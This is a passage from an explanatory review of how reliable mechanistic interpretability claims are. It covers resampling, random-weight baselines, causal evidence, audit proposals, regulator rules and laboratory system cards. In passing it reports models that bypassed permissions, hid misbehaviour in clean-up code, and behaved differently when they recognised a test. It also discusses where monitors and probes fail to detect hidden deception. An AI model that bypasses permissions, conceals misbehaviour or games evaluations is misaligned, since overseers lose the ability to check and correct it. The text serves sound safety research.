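The least demanding proposals concern a single model. Méloux and colleagues, whose work on circuit variance suggested a minimum mean overlap of 0.8, propose that researchers resample their prompts at least 100 times and report how much both the circuit and its error vary. They also propose varying the analysis settings and the strength of the intervention, and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under some settings. Resampling adds little computation to methods that average a score over prompts, because the software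 can store each prompt's scores and repeat only the averaging and selection.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose comparing results with those from untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues report a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews from the model's activations with better than chance accuracy.

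The remedy is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. In a simple version of the test, a finding that scores higher than all 19 random copies has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. For probes, such a test removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced other effects. Random copies need no training, so the test is feasible even for very large models. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it "a very low bar", since beating a random network doesn't show that an explanation is correct or the only one that fits. Its larger proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate and report the range of explanations compatible with the data.

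Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to match each claim to the kind of evidence behind it. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the two are associated. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations have a causal effect on refusal for the prompts tested. Neither result establishes that a particular jailbreak would have failed if the activations had been different. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

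They also point to transportability, a theory of when a causal effect measured in one setting applies in another. In a simple case, the effect in the new setting is a reweighted average,

$$\Delta^{*}=\sum_z \Delta(z)\,P^{*}(z)$$

where $\Delta(z)$ is the effect on prompts of type $z$ and $P^{*}(z)$ is the share of such prompts in the new setting. Suppose a steering vector raises refusals by 80 percentage points on English prompts and by 20 on others. A test set with 90 per cent English prompts gives an average of 74 points, but a service with equal shares should expect only 50.

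The formula helps with a change of prompts because the model, and therefore each $\Delta(z)$, stays the same. After retraining, each $\Delta(z)$ may change too, and a class claim requires evidence about whether it does. Transportability can make explicit the assumption that each $\Delta(z)$ stays the same, but it can't replace testing new copies. Joshi and colleagues present its use in interpretability as a research direction and don't offer a finished procedure.

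A set of online criteria for "mechanistic validity" is more concrete. Under *Criterion E5 — Robustness*, a claim about a circuit should hold for new prompts, a different model size and a held-out version of the task. For example, a circuit found with 15 sentence templates should work on 15 others. But the minimum reporting rule requires only one of the three tests. The model-size test is also easy to pass, because a classifier that has learned to recognise circuit components in GPT-2 Small needs only an F1 score above zero on another model. (F1 combines the share of its picks that are correct with the share of true components it finds.) If a tenth of the components belong to the circuit, a classifier that picks all of them scores 0.18. The score expected by chance, which researchers must also report, is therefore more informative than the pass mark.

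Barez and colleagues propose the broadest evaluation. They would score each method on whether its importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour it explains, how stable it is, whether the components it identifies are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether the explanation helps people. The last test compares how well people predict or repair the model's behaviour with and without the explanation, so a persuasive explanation would fail if it improved neither.

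Mahale offers a rule for evidence that companies submit to regulators. The company lists every analysis setting that a competent analyst could defend, runs them all, and uses fixed, published code to convert each result into a statement. The evidence is "filable" at tolerance $\alpha$ if the most common statement has a share $\pi^{*}$ of at least $1-\alpha$. In the study of GPT-2 Small, the most common statement had a share of 41 per cent, well below the 80 per cent needed at the loosest tolerance. The coarsest explanation for an affected person had only two possible versions, and even then the more common one reached 73 per cent.

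The filability rule doesn't require a regulator to decide which settings are correct, but the company chooses the list of settings, and a short list of similar ones makes agreement easy. Standardising the settings is also difficult. The treatment of removed edges and the choice of corrupted prompts together explained 79 per cent of the variation in circuit size, so a regulator might fix the treatment of removed edges. That alone would barely have changed how often the statements disagreed.

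### Proposals for audit and disclosure

Other proposals concern who can check a claim. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) begin *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with the dispute over how networks multiply permutations, in which two peer-reviewed papers disagreed and a third later concluded that each was partly right. They propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, which the field could use to develop guidelines. They also want auditors to trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Such a record would expose the hidden step in the deception example, because anyone claiming that a model has no deception feature would have to cite evidence that the SAE can find one.

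In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require each paper to list all its safety claims and the materials needed to check them. Claims with public materials would count as ordinary evidence. If publishing the materials would be dangerous, approved reviewers could examine them in confidence, and the claim would carry somewhat less weight. If nobody outside the company making the claim could see the materials, the claim could appear as background but could not support a conclusion that a model is safe to release.

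Few current claims would meet such a standard. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers. Outsiders could directly verify only about 13 of them (21 per cent) from the information released. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests and lack of access to the setting where the developer ran them.

### Where the standards conflict

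Requiring stable edges can rule out explanations that work. Makou and colleagues found copying circuits whose mean overlap was far below 0.8 but which worked equally well on each other's samples. The low overlap is evidence against a claim that the model relies on particular edges, but performance across samples matters more if the claim is only that these edges are sufficient for copying. A standard that used one threshold for both claims would misjudge one of them.

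A claim can also pass a stability test because it is vague. Mahale's largest circuits always produced the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, which is why results should also be compared with a random baseline. The smaller circuits in the same study beat that baseline because they were more consistent than random circuits of equal size, but they still disagreed too often for filing. Both tests are therefore needed, since passing one is weak evidence of passing the other.

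The word "seed" means different things in different proposals. In *F02 — Seed Variance*, a companion page to the robustness criterion, the seed determines which prompts the evaluation uses, and the default is 20 seeds. Barez and colleagues mean the seed of the interpretability method, which sets, for example, the starting weights of an SAE. Changing either seed doesn't retrain the language model. A developer who studied only one model could therefore accurately report that a finding was stable across 20 seeds, and a reader could mistake this for evidence about a class of models. Reports should specify what each seed changed.

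### Substitutes for retraining a frontier model

Testing a class claim on 59 copies of a frontier model would require 59 full training runs, and even five are impractical. Resources are also a problem when evaluating a single model completely, and Barez and colleagues concede that scoring all five of their dimensions may be prohibitively demanding in large studies. Researchers can use several less demanding sources of evidence, but each leaves a different gap.

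| Substitute | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many seeds of small models | How often the finding recurs at those sizes | Whether the rate is the same at full size |
| Repeated post-training of one pretrained model | Variation from post-training | Variation from pretraining |
| Checkpoints from one run | Whether the finding lasts as training continues | Whether another run would produce it |
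| Large open models from other developers | Whether the finding recurs despite many differences | Which difference is responsible if it doesn't |
| Copies with random weights | Whether the method reports the finding in untrained networks | Whether training produces it reliably |

Small models are the most useful substitute because researchers can train them with enough seeds to put a meaningful bound on the replication rate, and can check whether that rate changes with size. But extrapolating to larger models is risky for any property that varies with depth, as the stability of attention heads did in the models that Bali and colleagues trained.

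Repeating only the post-training resembles the change that a monitor must keep working through, because many updates to a deployed product change nothing else. It is much weaker evidence about a new pretraining run, where there is no reason to expect the same heads or coordinates.

### How laboratories use interpretability now

Developers publish a "system card" with each major model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic frequently uses activation-reading tools in these documents. Typical conclusions are that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate, or that it knew its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour. These claims are about one model, but they often imply a causal claim. For example, the conclusion about permissions is reassuring only if the model would have held back if it had thought the bypass was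 not allowed. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most of these case studies also lack a comparison with what a reader could conclude from the transcript alone, so it is unclear how much the tools added.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often, across a whole set of tests, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that both conditions were met. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

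A score of 6 requires a causal link between an internal state and a choice, and the tools in the CHIVE study rarely revealed such links. The comparison between models also assumes that the tools work equally well on each version. If the tools are more accurate on Mythos 5.2 than on its predecessors, the share could rise even if the model were no more aware of being tested. In a related criticism, cheema says the card gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without an estimate, readers can't tell how far to trust the behavioural tests, which are the main independent check on the tools' findings.

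Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such evidence in a larger argument that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The support for this claim includes Anthropic's assessment of the models themselves and its experience with earlier models, which requires generalising from some models to others. The report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Either would weaken the argument from earlier models. The objection about negative findings also applies, since failing to find misalignment is reassuring only if the search would have found it.

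METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

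The review was an outside opinion on a written argument and did not include a replication. Checking whether an interpretability finding holds would have required access to the model's activations and time to repeat the analysis.

### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. Under Annex IV, which Mahale quotes from the consolidated text of July 2026, they must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures people need to interpret its outputs. Article 86 gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Article 55 requires the largest general-purpose models to be evaluated with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art.

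These provisions don't specify an interpretability method or how closely two analysts have to agree, so a provider could describe a system's general logic without mentioning circuits. Mahale's results are therefore a warning to companies that might choose to file circuit evidence, but they don't show that the Act requires something impossible. They also come from only one small model and one task.

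Standardised protocols are hard to require before researchers agree on what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Requirements to report settings, baselines and failed tests could come sooner, because they don't depend on an agreed pass mark.

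### The pragmatic position

Some researchers think many of these robustness questions are the wrong ones to ask. On the pragmatic view, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others, researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal and judge a tool by its results on them. By this standard, a probe is worth using if it catches more misuse than a monitor reading the transcript, at the same false-alarm rate and on examples held out from the probe's training. It doesn't matter whether another seed would give the same direction or whether the direction is the model's "true" representation of misuse.

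This position suits frontier models because held-out tests need only the model being studied. It also sets a strict standard. The CHIVE study applied it to three well-known tools, and none passed, even though their outputs often looked informative.

Joshi and colleagues reply that a tool's success on a stand-in task is informative only if whatever made it succeed also holds in the real setting. They cite SAE-feature probes that failed when the data changed. A larger test set from the same source would not have revealed the problem. Understanding why a probe works can suggest which changes will break it, and so which tests to add.

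The pragmatic standard is enough for a monitor whose successes and failures people can later check, provided the developer retests it after each update. It is least helpful for hidden deception, which is where developers most want to look inside a model. Nobody has confirmed examples of hidden deception from ordinary training, so any held-out test has to use artificial ones, and the standard then also depends on how well results from planted behaviour carry over to unplanted behaviour.

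### Minimum checks for each claim

The following table synthesizes the evidence and proposals above and does not come from any published standard. It separates positive from negative claims about a deployed model because they fail in different ways.

| Claim | Minimum checks | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| This deployed model has property X | Repeat the analysis with new prompts, other defensible settings and new seeds for the tool; compare with random-weight copies; intervene and check behaviour on held-out prompts | The finding depends on the analysis, or the model doesn't use what the tool found |
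| This deployed model lacks property X | All repeats above; plant the property in copies of the model and measure how often the tool finds it; compare with behavioural tests | The tool could have missed the property, so its silence is weak evidence |
| This monitor will keep working after an update | Retest every version on fixed and newly collected examples; compare with a monitor that reads only the transcript; refit if the score falls below a limit set in advance | The developer can't rely on the old monitor for the new version |
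| Models of this kind work this way | Define the class; test independently trained copies and report the lower bound; vary each design choice that the class includes; use a description that doesn't depend on component numbers | The finding belongs to some runs or designs, and the claim has to be narrower |
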